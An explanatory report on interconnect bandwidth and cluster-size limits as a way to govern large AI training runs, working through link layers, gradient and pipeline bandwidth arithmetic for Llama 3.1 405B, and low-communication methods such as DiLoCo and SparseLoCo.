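# Limits on interconnect bandwidth and cluster size as a way to govern AI training on any kind of processor

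## What are the links between AI chips, and what would it mean to limit them?

An interconnect is a link that carries data between processors. In an AI data centre, these links range from the wiring inside a single component to the fibre-optic cable between buildings. An interconnect limit is a rule or device that caps how fast data may pass over them. The United States wrote one into its chip export rules in 2022, and researchers have since proposed others to govern the training of the largest AI models. Hardware rules more often concern how many calculations a processor performs per second. An interconnect limit applies to the traffic between processors, so it might still work if processors one day computed with light or with analog circuits. That depends on why processors exchange data.

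### Why training takes many chips

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and calculates the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter that would reduce the error. This list of adjustments, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model. The computer applies the adjustments and repeats the process with a new batch, many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. During inference, the computer only runs inputs through the model to produce outputs, without changing the parameters or computing a gradient.

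Both jobs run on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One accelerator cannot train a frontier model, first because it has too little memory. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the memory needed for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, at up to 10.8 terabytes. That covers only the parameters and the running records that training keeps about them. NVIDIA's current accelerator, the Rubin GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding 10.8 terabytes would take 38 of them.

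The second reason is that a single chip would take too long. Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, on some 20,000 GPUs running for 90 to 100 days. A single Rubin running at its full rated speed for 8-bit training arithmetic would need about 39 years to do the same work. At 35% of rated speed, which the best laboratories reached in 2024, it would need more than a century. Training runs have grown since GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, imply that Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twenty times as many as GPT-4.

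Developers therefore divide the work. In data parallelism, the simplest method, each group of accelerators holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then pool their gradients at every step so that every copy gets the same update. Other methods split the model itself, so accelerators must pass intermediate results to one another during a step, which requires even faster links.

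### Units

Published link speeds are easy to misread because network engineers usually count bits, chip makers often count bytes, and the abbreviations differ only by a capital letter. A byte is eight bits, so 100 GB/s is eight times as fast as 100 Gb/s. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, give the time to move a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 100 Gb/s link as 22.2 hours. Over a 100 GB/s link, it would take under three hours.

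Most of these links carry data both ways at once, and chip makers tend to report the sum of the two flows, which is twice the one-way figure. Someone who confuses bits with bytes and also confuses one-way with bidirectional bandwidth can be wrong by a factor of sixteen, a large error for a legal threshold.

Bandwidth figures also vary in what they describe, which may be one accelerator, a rack or a whole network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which announces a data centre near Atlanta, lists 1.8 TB of bandwidth between GPUs for each rack of 72 GPUs, but that is the figure for one GPU. The rack's total is 130 TB/s, according to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*.

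### The layers of links, from the inside out

The innermost links are microscopic wires on a die, a single piece of silicon. NVIDIA did not give their speed in its July 2026 description of the Rubin GPU. But Rubin's memory feeds its two dies at up to 22 TB/s (NVIDIA's product page lists 19.2), so the wiring of each die must carry at least about 10 TB/s.

The next level is the package, the housing that holds one or more dies and is sold as a single component. In Blackwell Ultra, Rubin's predecessor, NVIDIA connects two dies with a 10 TB/s link. The pair appears to buyers as one chip and to software as one accelerator.

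The scale-up network connects accelerators within a server or rack so closely that they act almost as one. NVIDIA's version is NVLink, and the company's technical posts give its bandwidth for Rubin as 3.6 TB/s per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* specifies that this figure is bidirectional, so the one-way rate is 1.8 TB/s. NVIDIA's product page now lists 3 TB/s, without explaining the difference. According to NVIDIA, the links in a rack of 72 Rubins use nine switch trays and 5,000 copper cables with a total length of over two miles.

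The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. It is a switched network, slower than the scale-up links within a rack, and usually runs on InfiniBand or Ethernet. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reseller's copy of NVIDIA's launch post, gives its bandwidth as 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, or 0.2 TB/s each way, which is a ninth of the scale-up rate. NVIDIA's product page lists 0.45 TB/s for the same GPU. The two figures agree if the second counts both directions and includes an additional 800 Gb/s adapter shared by four GPUs, which brings each GPU to 1.8 Tb/s, or 0.225 TB/s each way. One scale-out network, Google's Virgo, can link 134,000 TPUs, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026).

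The outermost links run between sites. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Microsoft planned a network of over 300 Tb/s between its main AI regions, expandable to more than 10,000 Tb/s. A whole data centre has to share that bandwidth, and the same source estimates that each of Microsoft's newest buildings holds more than 150,000 GPUs. If one building had all 300 Tb/s to itself, each GPU's share would be about 2 Gb/s, compared with the 800 Gb/s that Microsoft provides between GPUs on the site.

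| Layer | What it joins | Approximate one-way rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a die | Circuits on one piece of silicon | At least 10 TB/s per die (inferred from memory speed) |
| Inside a package | Two dies sold as one accelerator | 10 TB/s (direction not stated) |
| Scale-up | Accelerators in a rack | 1.8 TB/s per accelerator |
| Scale-out | Racks in a cluster | 0.2 TB/s per accelerator |
| Between sites | Data centres | 0.00025 TB/s per accelerator, if 150,000 share 300 Tb/s |

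Developers plan around these drops in speed. According to Patel and Nishball, developers in 2024 usually kept the most communication-heavy way of splitting a model inside a server, kept a less demanding one within an "island" of well-connected machines, and exchanged only gradients between islands. An interconnect limit would add another drop in speed at a point the developer had not chosen.

### Three kinds of rule

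The general case for governing AI through hardware is that hardware is hard to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and send them around the world, while chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies. They single out fast communication between accelerators as a place where a regulator could check or enforce compliance. A regulator could intervene there in at least three ways.

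One way to limit these links is to cap the link speed of each chip, as the United States did in 2022. The cap applies to the chip when it is sold, and officials can check compliance with a specification sheet and a laboratory test. Buyers may still connect as many slow-linked chips as their budget allows.

A cap on how much hardware may be joined instead lets accelerators within a permitted group communicate at full speed, while making traffic to anything outside the group slow or impossible. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted links between components as one possible basis for this, which could show which accelerators belong to a cluster and restrict their number. Such a cap requires much more of the hardware. The mechanism must keep working for years in a building that the regulated party controls, and the same researchers list tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly states, as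 an unsolved problem.

A meter records how much data passes over a link, and perhaps between which devices, without restricting the traffic. An inspector can then compare the record with what the developer has declared. Of the three, a meter burdens law-abiding users least, although its records could expose trade secrets. It is useful only if someone is willing to act on the readings.

Inference complicates these limits because it uses the same links as training. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each fragment of text to a few specialised sub-networks that may sit on different GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises NVLink heavily for running them. A speed cap aimed at training would also slow inference on these models. A meter might be able to distinguish the two uses, since training produces synchronised bursts of traffic that last milliseconds, but this is a guess about what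 its records would show.

### The argument in four premises

A substrate is the physical medium that does the computing, which is digital electronics today and perhaps light or analog circuits later. The claim that links could be used to control AI training on any substrate rests on four premises. If the first or second is false, a limit would not hinder training much. If the third is false, a limit might restrain today's GPUs but not their successors. If the fourth is false, nobody could apply a limit.

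The first premise is that frontier training needs many devices. The arithmetic above and the clusters companies build both support this. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site alone holds the equivalent of 769,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 accelerators, and Koley and Singh describe software that can run up to a million TPUs as one logical cluster. The premise would be false if a single device became powerful enough to train a frontier model, or if frontier models came to need far less computing. It could also fail because of how a rule defines a device. NVIDIA describes its 72-GPU rack as acting like one giant GPU and plans a version with 576 GPUs. If a rule counted each rack as one device, it would cover very few devices.

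Those devices must also exchange a great deal of data. Siman-Tov and Singh call the training of large models "heavily network-bound". *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025) cites industry analyses in which communication takes 35% to 70% of training time, though Jung's employer, Panmnesia, develops interconnect technology and stands to benefit from a high figure. In Epoch AI's scenario, exchanging gradients alone to train a model of 72 trillion parameters across 23 sites would require 6,000 Tb/s between neighbouring sites, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic.

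This second premise would be false if a method let groups of devices work alone for long stretches or send less data to each other. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes early work on such methods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that training over the ordinary internet is technically feasible even at frontier scale, and doubts only that decentralised developers will gather enough computing power this decade. That doubt doesn't apply to a company that already owns several data centres. A change in what training consists of could also make the premise false. Microsoft now describes training as a range of workloads that includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scored results. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large run to go to such attempts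 and to generating artificial training data, both of which are easier to spread out.

The claim about substrates depends on the third premise, that the need to communicate comes from the training algorithm and would remain if the devices were made of something else. If two copies of a model must agree on a correction to every parameter, they have to exchange those corrections whether the processors compute with transistors or light. The premise would be false if a new substrate brought with it a training method that needed no shared gradient. It is also only partly true of today's traffic. Accelerators split up individual layers of a model largely because each has too little memory to hold the whole model, and memory size is a property of the device. A processor with far more memory would need less of this splitting, and so less of the fastest communication. The premise therefore seems stronger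 for gradients passing between copies of a model than for the traffic inside a rack.

Lastly, the links have to be separate, visible parts that someone can control, and many of them are. Cables, switch trays and the plug-in transceivers that turn electrical signals into light all take up space, cost money and come from identifiable suppliers. The premise would fail if the links disappeared into the chips, as the connection between Blackwell Ultra's two dies already has. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switch replaces the plug-in transceivers with optical parts inside the switch's package. The premise would also fail if the parts stayed visible but became too ordinary to restrict. Microsoft says it built its scale-out network on Ethernet partly to use commodity hardware, and an inspector who finds a commodity switch can't tell from that alone whether it serves a training run.

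## How much data must chips exchange to train a large model?

How strict an interconnect limit must be depends on what data the accelerators exchange, which depends on how the developer divides the model among them. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained in 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published its configuration in unusual detail, although the largest training runs have since grown more than tenfold.

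The model has 126 layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, called activations, and each layer multiplies these lists by large tables of parameters. In training, a batch of tokens passes forward through the layers, and the computer then works backward through them to calculate the gradient. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and batches of about 16.8 million tokens.

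### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism divides the batch among copies of the whole model, which average their gradients once per step. The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how many tokens each copy has processed.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages, each held on different accelerators. On the forward pass, each stage sends every token's activations to the next stage. On the backward pass, each stage sends an equally long list of corrections for every token to the stage before it. To keep the later stages from waiting while the first one works through the whole batch, the developer splits the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the pipeline. Some waiting remains, and *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the idle share of a simple schedule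 as (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m), for P stages and m micro-batches. Meta used 16 stages and gave each copy of the model 16 sequences of text per step. If each sequence was one micro-batch, a simple schedule would have left the GPUs idle for 15/31 of the time, or almost half. Meta reduced this by giving each GPU several separate blocks of layers, which meant sending every token across the links more often.

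Tensor parallelism splits each layer across accelerators. Each accelerator holds a slice of every parameter table and computes part of the result. The accelerators have to add up these partial results before the next multiplication can begin, so they exchange activations several times per layer and often can't do other work while they wait.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. At every layer that has experts, a small routing function picks one or more of them for each token, and the token's activations go to the accelerators that hold those experts. Because the choice depends on the text, the traffic is irregular, and any accelerator in the group may need to send data to any other.

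Developers match these methods to the layers of links. Meta kept tensor parallelism within each eight-GPU server, over NVLink. It ran each pipeline across 16 servers, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, and it ran 128 copies in parallel over the scale-out network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar order for Llama 4, on a network that spans several buildings. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Tensor-parallel exchanges stay on the fastest links because the GPUs can't keep computing during them. Gradient exchanges are large, but the GPUs can do most of the sending while they compute. Each group of about 4,000 GPUs trains a full copy of the model, and the groups combine gradients once at the end of each step, across buildings if necessary. The traffic that travels farthest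 is therefore the least frequent, and a bandwidth limit between pods would slow it first.

### The bandwidth that gradients need

A short calculation gives the rate at which copies must exchange gradients. Suppose a model has N parameters and each copy processes b tokens per step. With 16-bit (two-byte) entries, the gradient takes up 2N bytes. Each copy has to send that much and receive an averaged gradient of the same size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two on the forward pass and four on the backward pass, so a step takes 6Nb operations. If the accelerators that hold one copy perform F operations per second between them, the step lasts 6Nb/F seconds. The required bandwidth is the data divided by the time:

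2N ÷ (6Nb/F) = F/(3b) bytes per second, each way.

Model size cancels out because a model ten times as large has a gradient ten times as large but also takes ten times as long to process the same tokens. The required bandwidth does grow with F. A Rubin GPU at 35% of its rated 8-bit speed performs about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 15 times as many as one of Meta's H100s achieved. Faster chips therefore make a fixed cap on bandwidth more restrictive, unless developers also give each copy of the model more tokens per step.

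Meta's figures can be used to check the formula. Each GPU averaged 400 trillion operations per second, so F for a 128-GPU copy was 5.12 × 10¹⁶. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so b was 131,072. With these values, the formula gives 130 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate 131 GB/s each way directly from the gradient, which they put at 812 GB per 6.2-second step. A copy on 128 Rubins with the same number of tokens would need about 2 TB/s.

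Splitting a cluster into more copies of the model reduces F and b in the same proportion, so the rate per copy depends only on the whole cluster's throughput and the total batch size. Meta's other training phases illustrate this. With half as many GPUs and the same total batch, the formula gives 70 GB/s per copy. For training on long documents, Meta used eight copies of 2,048 GPUs each, and the formula gives 124 GB/s per copy, almost the same as for a 128-GPU copy. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because long documents add arithmetic that the formula ignores.) A cap on a pod's total traffic would therefore restrict pods of 128 and 2,048 GPUs about equally, as long as each held one copy, whereas a cap per GPU would be sixteen times as severe for the smaller pod.

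For ordinary training, 131 GB/s is a low estimate. Scher and Thiergart assume a central server adds up the gradients, so each copy of the model sends its gradient only once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that without such a server, each participant must send almost twice the size of the gradient and receive as much. Meta also added up its gradients in 32-bit numbers. If the updated parameters came back as 16-bit numbers, each copy sent about 6N bytes per step instead of 2N, or 390 GB/s. Methods that compress gradients or exchange them less often reduce the bandwidth needed, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

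Even 390 GB/s averages only 3 GB/s for each of the 128 GPUs, or about 6% of each GPU's 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) link. But gradients are complete only near the end of a step, so most of the traffic comes in a burst. Each GPU had to send 19 GB, which would take 0.4 seconds at full link speed and 3.8 seconds at a tenth of it. If none of that overlapped with computation, the slower link would lengthen a 6.2-second step by more than half. Halving the link speed would add at most about 0.4 seconds. Meta itself built the top level of this network, which joins pods of 3,072 GPUs, with a seventh of the capacity of the levels below.

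A mixture-of-experts model needs a correction. Every parameter has an entry in the gradient, but each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the step is shorter than 6Nb/F. The required rate becomes

F/(3b) × (total parameters ÷ parameters used per token).

If Llama had been a sparse model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its 128-GPU copies would have needed 1.3 TB/s each way instead of 131 GB/s. Larger batches might offset part of this increase, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found no settled evidence on how much larger batches can be when training sparse models.

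### Pipeline and tensor traffic

Pipeline stages exchange much less data. Each stage of Llama sent the next 16,384 activations of two bytes each, or 33 KB, per token, and the same amount returned on the backward pass. Each copy of the model processed about 21,000 tokens per second, so the link between two stages carried roughly 0.7 GB/s each way, less than a hundredth of the rate for gradients. This figure excludes the extra crossings from Meta's schedule.

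In general, the rate between stages is F × d/(3N), where d is the number of activations per token. As models grow, d usually increases much more slowly than the number of parameters, N, so a larger model needs less pipeline bandwidth for the same computing power. *Agora* (2026), which analyzes training over the internet, similarly concludes that communication constraints relax as models grow.

This matters because a developer might respond to a cap by stretching one pipeline across many pods, instead of giving each pod its own copy of the model. This would gain little for a model of Llama's size. Every pod would have to pass on every token in the batch, about 2.7 million per second, and the links between pods would carry 88 GB/s each way, only a third less than with gradients. (This ignores the fact that 126 layers can't be divided among 128 pods.) If the model were 128 times as deep, each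 pod would hold a stage as large as all of Llama, tokens would move through at 1/128 of the rate, and the traffic would fall to 0.7 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart consider a model of this kind when they test their own proposed cap, which they set far lower still.

Tensor parallelism requires the most bandwidth by far. A standard layer has two parts, one that relates tokens to each other and one that processes them separately, and each part needs an exchange on the forward pass and another on the backward pass. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, each GPU in a group of eight must receive about 230 KB per token for every layer it works on. Over one of Llama's training steps, that comes to 237 GB per GPU, or an average of 38 GB/s. Si and colleagues put links between servers at about an eighth of the speed of NVLink. At that speed, the exchanges would take 4.7 seconds per step instead of 0.6,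 and the GPUs would spend much of the extra time waiting. A limit on each chip's own links could affect this traffic, but a limit on links between pods wouldn't, because the traffic stays inside them.

With expert parallelism, a model as wide as Llama would send 33 KB per token at each expert layer on the forward pass and another 33 KB on the backward pass. This assumes, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do, that each token goes to one expert. A model that routes each token to several experts would send correspondingly more.

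| Method | What accelerators send | How often | Usual links | Average need of Llama 3.1 405B, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | Scale-out, up to and between buildings | 131 GB/s per 128-GPU copy (1 GB/s per GPU) |
| Pipeline | Activations and their corrections | At every stage boundary, for each micro-batch | Scale-out | 0.7 GB/s per boundary |
| Tensor | Partial results | Four times per layer, for each micro-batch | Scale-up | 38 GB/s per GPU |
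| Expert | Activations of routed tokens | At every expert layer, for each micro-batch | Scale-up or scale-out | None (the model has no experts) |

### What happens when links slow down

Averages don't show how much of its traffic a job can send while it computes. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded which messages each GPU sent during real jobs and which operations had to wait for them, then calculated the shortest possible running time at other link speeds. For the largest job, on 4,096 GPUs, their calculated time was within 10% of the time measured on the hardware.

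The two training jobs responded very differently to slower links. Llama 70B, on 128 GPUs, slowed sharply once links fell below 200 Gb/s, and at 20 Gb/s each step took nearly 30 times as long as at the baseline. (The baseline was presumably faster than the 200 Gb/s links of the machine used, since in a model of this kind a tenfold cut in bandwidth can't slow a job more than tenfold.) Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, hardly slowed, because computation took up most of its running time. The correction for mixtures of experts alone would suggest the opposite. The jobs ran on different GPUs with different networks, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results make it seem unlikely that a single threshold would slow all training by a predictable factor. The calculations also stop at 10 Gb/s per link, so they don't show what a much tighter cap would do to Grok-1.

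Bonato and colleagues also varied latency, the delay before a message starts to arrive. Latencies between 1 and 50 microseconds, the normal range inside a data centre, made almost no difference. At one millisecond, Grok's step time rose by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs, but from about 11 seconds to 31 seconds on 4,096 GPUs. In principle, a device that delayed messages could therefore slow large clusters with little effect on small ones. But much of the slowdown comes from passing data around a ring of over a thousand servers. The calculation kept this recorded communication pattern fixed, whereas a developer facing such a delay would switch to one with fewer hops.

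### The network of a frontier cluster

The clearest public description of a current training network is *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the companies that built the network. It covers clusters that OpenAI and Microsoft use to train frontier models, and one pretraining job that ran on 75,000 GPUs. OpenAI reports in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) that its site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers use the same technology.

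Each NVIDIA GB200 GPU in these clusters has a network adapter rated at 800 Gb/s, twice the speed of Meta's links in 2024. The adapter splits this into four links of 200 Gb/s or eight of 100 Gb/s, each of which leads to a separate parallel network. Slower links let each switch serve more ports. A 51.2 Tb/s switch can serve 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 at 100 Gb/s. With 512 ports per switch, two tiers of switches can join 131,072 GPUs, whereas the conventional design needs three tiers to join half as many. The design has enough capacity for any half of the cluster to communicate with the other half at full speed. In tests between two machines, Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 Gb/s, with delays of 5.1 microseconds between GPUs that share a first-tier switch and 6.5 microseconds between those that don't.

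Software spreads every transfer over hundreds of paths and abandons any path that loses data. When one second-tier switch failed during the 75,000-GPU job, throughput dipped briefly and then recovered, and rebooting the switch had no effect. Failures in the links between adapters and first-tier switches are more disruptive. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver repeatedly interrupted four of these links, three of them to servers in the job. The throughput of the whole job fell by about a quarter for a minute, because all the GPUs work in lockstep and wait for the slowest.

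This suggests that an interconnect limit should apply where the adapter meets the network. Restricting a few links deeper inside would achieve little, because traffic would flow around them. Port speed would also be a poor basis for a rule, because in these clusters a GPU may communicate at 800 Gb/s through ports that each run at only 100 Gb/s.

### Limits from latency and batch size

Enlarging the batch reduces the bandwidth each copy needs, which is the cluster's throughput divided by three times the batch size, but diminishing returns limit how far a developer can use this to cope with a cap. A gradient computed from more tokens is a more precise estimate of how to improve the model, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra precision barely helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this size grows with the sixth root of the computing used in training. A run using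 a thousand times as much computing could then use a batch only about three times as large. If it had to finish in the same time, each copy would need about 300 times the bandwidth.

They built a model of distributed training to find where such pressures would end the growth of training runs. Finishing a larger run in a fixed time takes more GPUs, so each GPU gets a smaller block of every matrix multiplication. The arithmetic in a block shrinks like the volume of a cube, while the data to exchange shrinks only like its surface, so eventually the links can't move data fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. In the model, three-month runs on H100s reached this point at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly forty times the estimate for Grok 4. Beyond that, the share of the hardware's capacity in use fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit for the older A100 was slightly higher, at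 3 × 10²⁸. From the A100 to the H100, a server's arithmetic speed more than tripled while its network bandwidth only doubled.

Delay sets a second limit, which more bandwidth cannot remove. The paper's simplified calculation assumes batches of 4 million tokens, a model of 100 layers with two multiplications each, 20 training tokens per parameter, and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication. A forward and backward pass involves 400 multiplications in sequence, so it takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many GPUs share the work. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, so the largest model that could be trained in that time would have about 440 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10³¹ operations. The delays measured in OpenAI's network suggest that the allowance for latency is still realistic.

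The assumption about batches is much less certain. Researchers at DeepSeek had reported that the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of computing, which would raise the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this optimistic but said the question had received far too little study. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still repeats the original two limits. However, the 2024 baseline had NVLink only among the eight GPUs of a server, and NVIDIA now extends it across racks of 72. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most extreme case of this kind, with NVLink speeds across the whole cluster, the first limit rose to 4 × 10²⁹.

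The same analysis gives a rough estimate of how much a rule limiting bandwidth could restrict training. In its simplified formula, the largest run that keeps the GPUs busy varies with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers. Halving that bandwidth would cut the limit for H100s sixteenfold, to about 10²⁷ operations, only a little above the largest runs known in 2025. This relationship holds only while developers split individual layers across servers, and the authors warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. A developer could also exceed the limit by buying more GPUs and accepting some idle time, since the paper finds that adding GPUs in the bandwidth-limited range still speeds up training, though less efficiently.

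## Can training be redesigned to need far less communication?

The bandwidth figures so far are for training in which all copies of a model synchronize every correction before any of them takes the next step. Low-communication training drops this requirement. Groups of accelerators, called workers, train separately for many steps and then exchange updates, often in compressed form. A worker can be a single server or a whole data centre, and the accelerators inside it still use fast links. These methods therefore reduce only the traffic between groups, which is the traffic that a limit between pods would restrict.

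### How DiLoCo works

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a technique for training on data scattered across many separate devices. One round has four steps:

1. Every worker starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains on its own share of the data for H steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.) Worker i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
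3. Each worker calculates its total change, θ − θᵢ, and the workers average these changes to get Δ.
4. A second, outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. Every worker receives the result and begins the next round.

The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ from θ, which averages the workers' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total of changes, m ← βm + Δ, and then updates the parameters by θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm). Here α sets the step size and β sets how slowly old changes fade. The model therefore moves further in directions that recur from round to round.

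Δ has one entry per parameter, so a single exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. But exchanges happen only once every H steps, which cuts the average rate from F/(3b) to F/(3bH). Unlike the ways of dividing work described earlier, which only change where the arithmetic happens, this one also changes the result of training, so only experiments can show whether the model is worse.

In the main 2023 experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters, with 500 inner steps per round. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a model trained by data parallelism with the same data and computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, so lower is better. A replication called OpenDiLoCo extended the method to 1.1 billion parameters in 2024.

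The best evidence on larger models comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight workers and 30 inner steps, tuning the settings for each. With eight workers, the loss (the model's prediction error, measured here on text it was not trained on) was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. They then used the trends from these runs to choose settings for a 10-billion-parameter model. Its loss was slightly lower than with data parallelism when they used two workers and 0.3% higher when they used four.

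A difference of 0.3% is small. In the paper's fitted law for data parallelism, loss falls with the 0.095th power of model size, and the computing used grows with the square of model size. On that basis, about 6% more computing would make up the difference. A company with four data centres could easily afford this. The four-worker penalty had stopped shrinking, however. It was already about 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, so the paper's conclusion that DiLoCo keeps gaining on data parallelism as models grow has weaker support above that size. (The researchers did not tune the settings of the largest models, which may have hurt them.)

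Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches, and that the best batch size grew roughly with the cube root of the number of workers. This loosens the batch-size limit described above, since larger batches mean fewer steps and fewer exchanges. It is presumably why they report a more than hundredfold reduction in total traffic with only 30 inner steps.

### Spreading out the exchange

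The original DiLoCo sends the whole update in one burst while the workers wait, so if the accelerators are to stay busy, the bandwidth it needs falls by less than a factor of H. Charles and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B and found that data parallelism needed 324 Gb/s between sites to keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo with 100 inner steps needed 34 Gb/s, about a tenth as much.

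In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes. First, they divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and staggered the exchanges. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, the workers exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. This lowers the peak bandwidth needed without changing the total data sent. Second, they had the workers keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated version arrives a few steps later, each worker blends it with its own newer version. Third, they sent each entry as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one and found no loss of quality.

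The researchers' simulations covered models of 1 to 100 billion parameters and found that 1 to 5 Gb/s kept accelerators computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. They also trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with two workers and reported quality similar to that of data parallelism. For Meta's Llama configuration, using 100 inner steps and 4-bit entries would cut what each copy sends from 131 GB/s to about 0.33 GB/s.

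According to Epoch AI, this combination cuts the bandwidth needed a hundredfold. In its 23-site training scenario, the bandwidth between neighbouring sites would fall from 6,000 Tb/s to 60 Tb/s, less than a third of the capacity of the MAREA cable.

Google has since removed the need for workers to keep pace with one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), each worker sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs. The program can update a fragment as soon as one worker has sent it, but waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to workers that have processed more data. In a test with eight workers, a model of 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.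 Results were also comparable for a dense model of 9 billion parameters (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and for mixture-of-experts models that used up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

This design was meant mainly to improve reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, data parallelism spent 58% of its time on useful work, while the decoupled version spent 88%. The researchers also combined two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. A company might therefore adopt low-communication training for these benefits before any rule limited its interconnect bandwidth. A limit based on the needs of ordinary data parallelism would then have little effect on that company.

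### Sending less in each exchange

Developers can also compress the update. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, as Streaming DiLoCo does. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Either would discard information if used alone, so most methods add error feedback, in which each worker keeps what it didn't send and adds it to its next update. If e is the stored remainder, then in each round the worker

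- sets e ← βe + Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is its own latest change
- sends the largest entries of e, rounded to a few bits
- subtracts what it sent from e.

A small but persistent correction therefore accumulates until it is large enough to send.

CocktailSGD, an early method from 2023, combined several kinds of compression and cut traffic 117-fold, but only for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to training from scratch. Workers still communicate at every step, but each GPU sends up to 85 times less data. Models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters reached about the same loss as with ordinary training.

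SparseLoCo combines compression with long stretches of separate training. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, compared it with the alternatives on a model of 512 million parameters, with eight workers and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both used 15 inner steps. Multiplying the size of each update by the number of exchanges gives the total that each worker had to send:

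| Method | Share of entries sent | Size of each update | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

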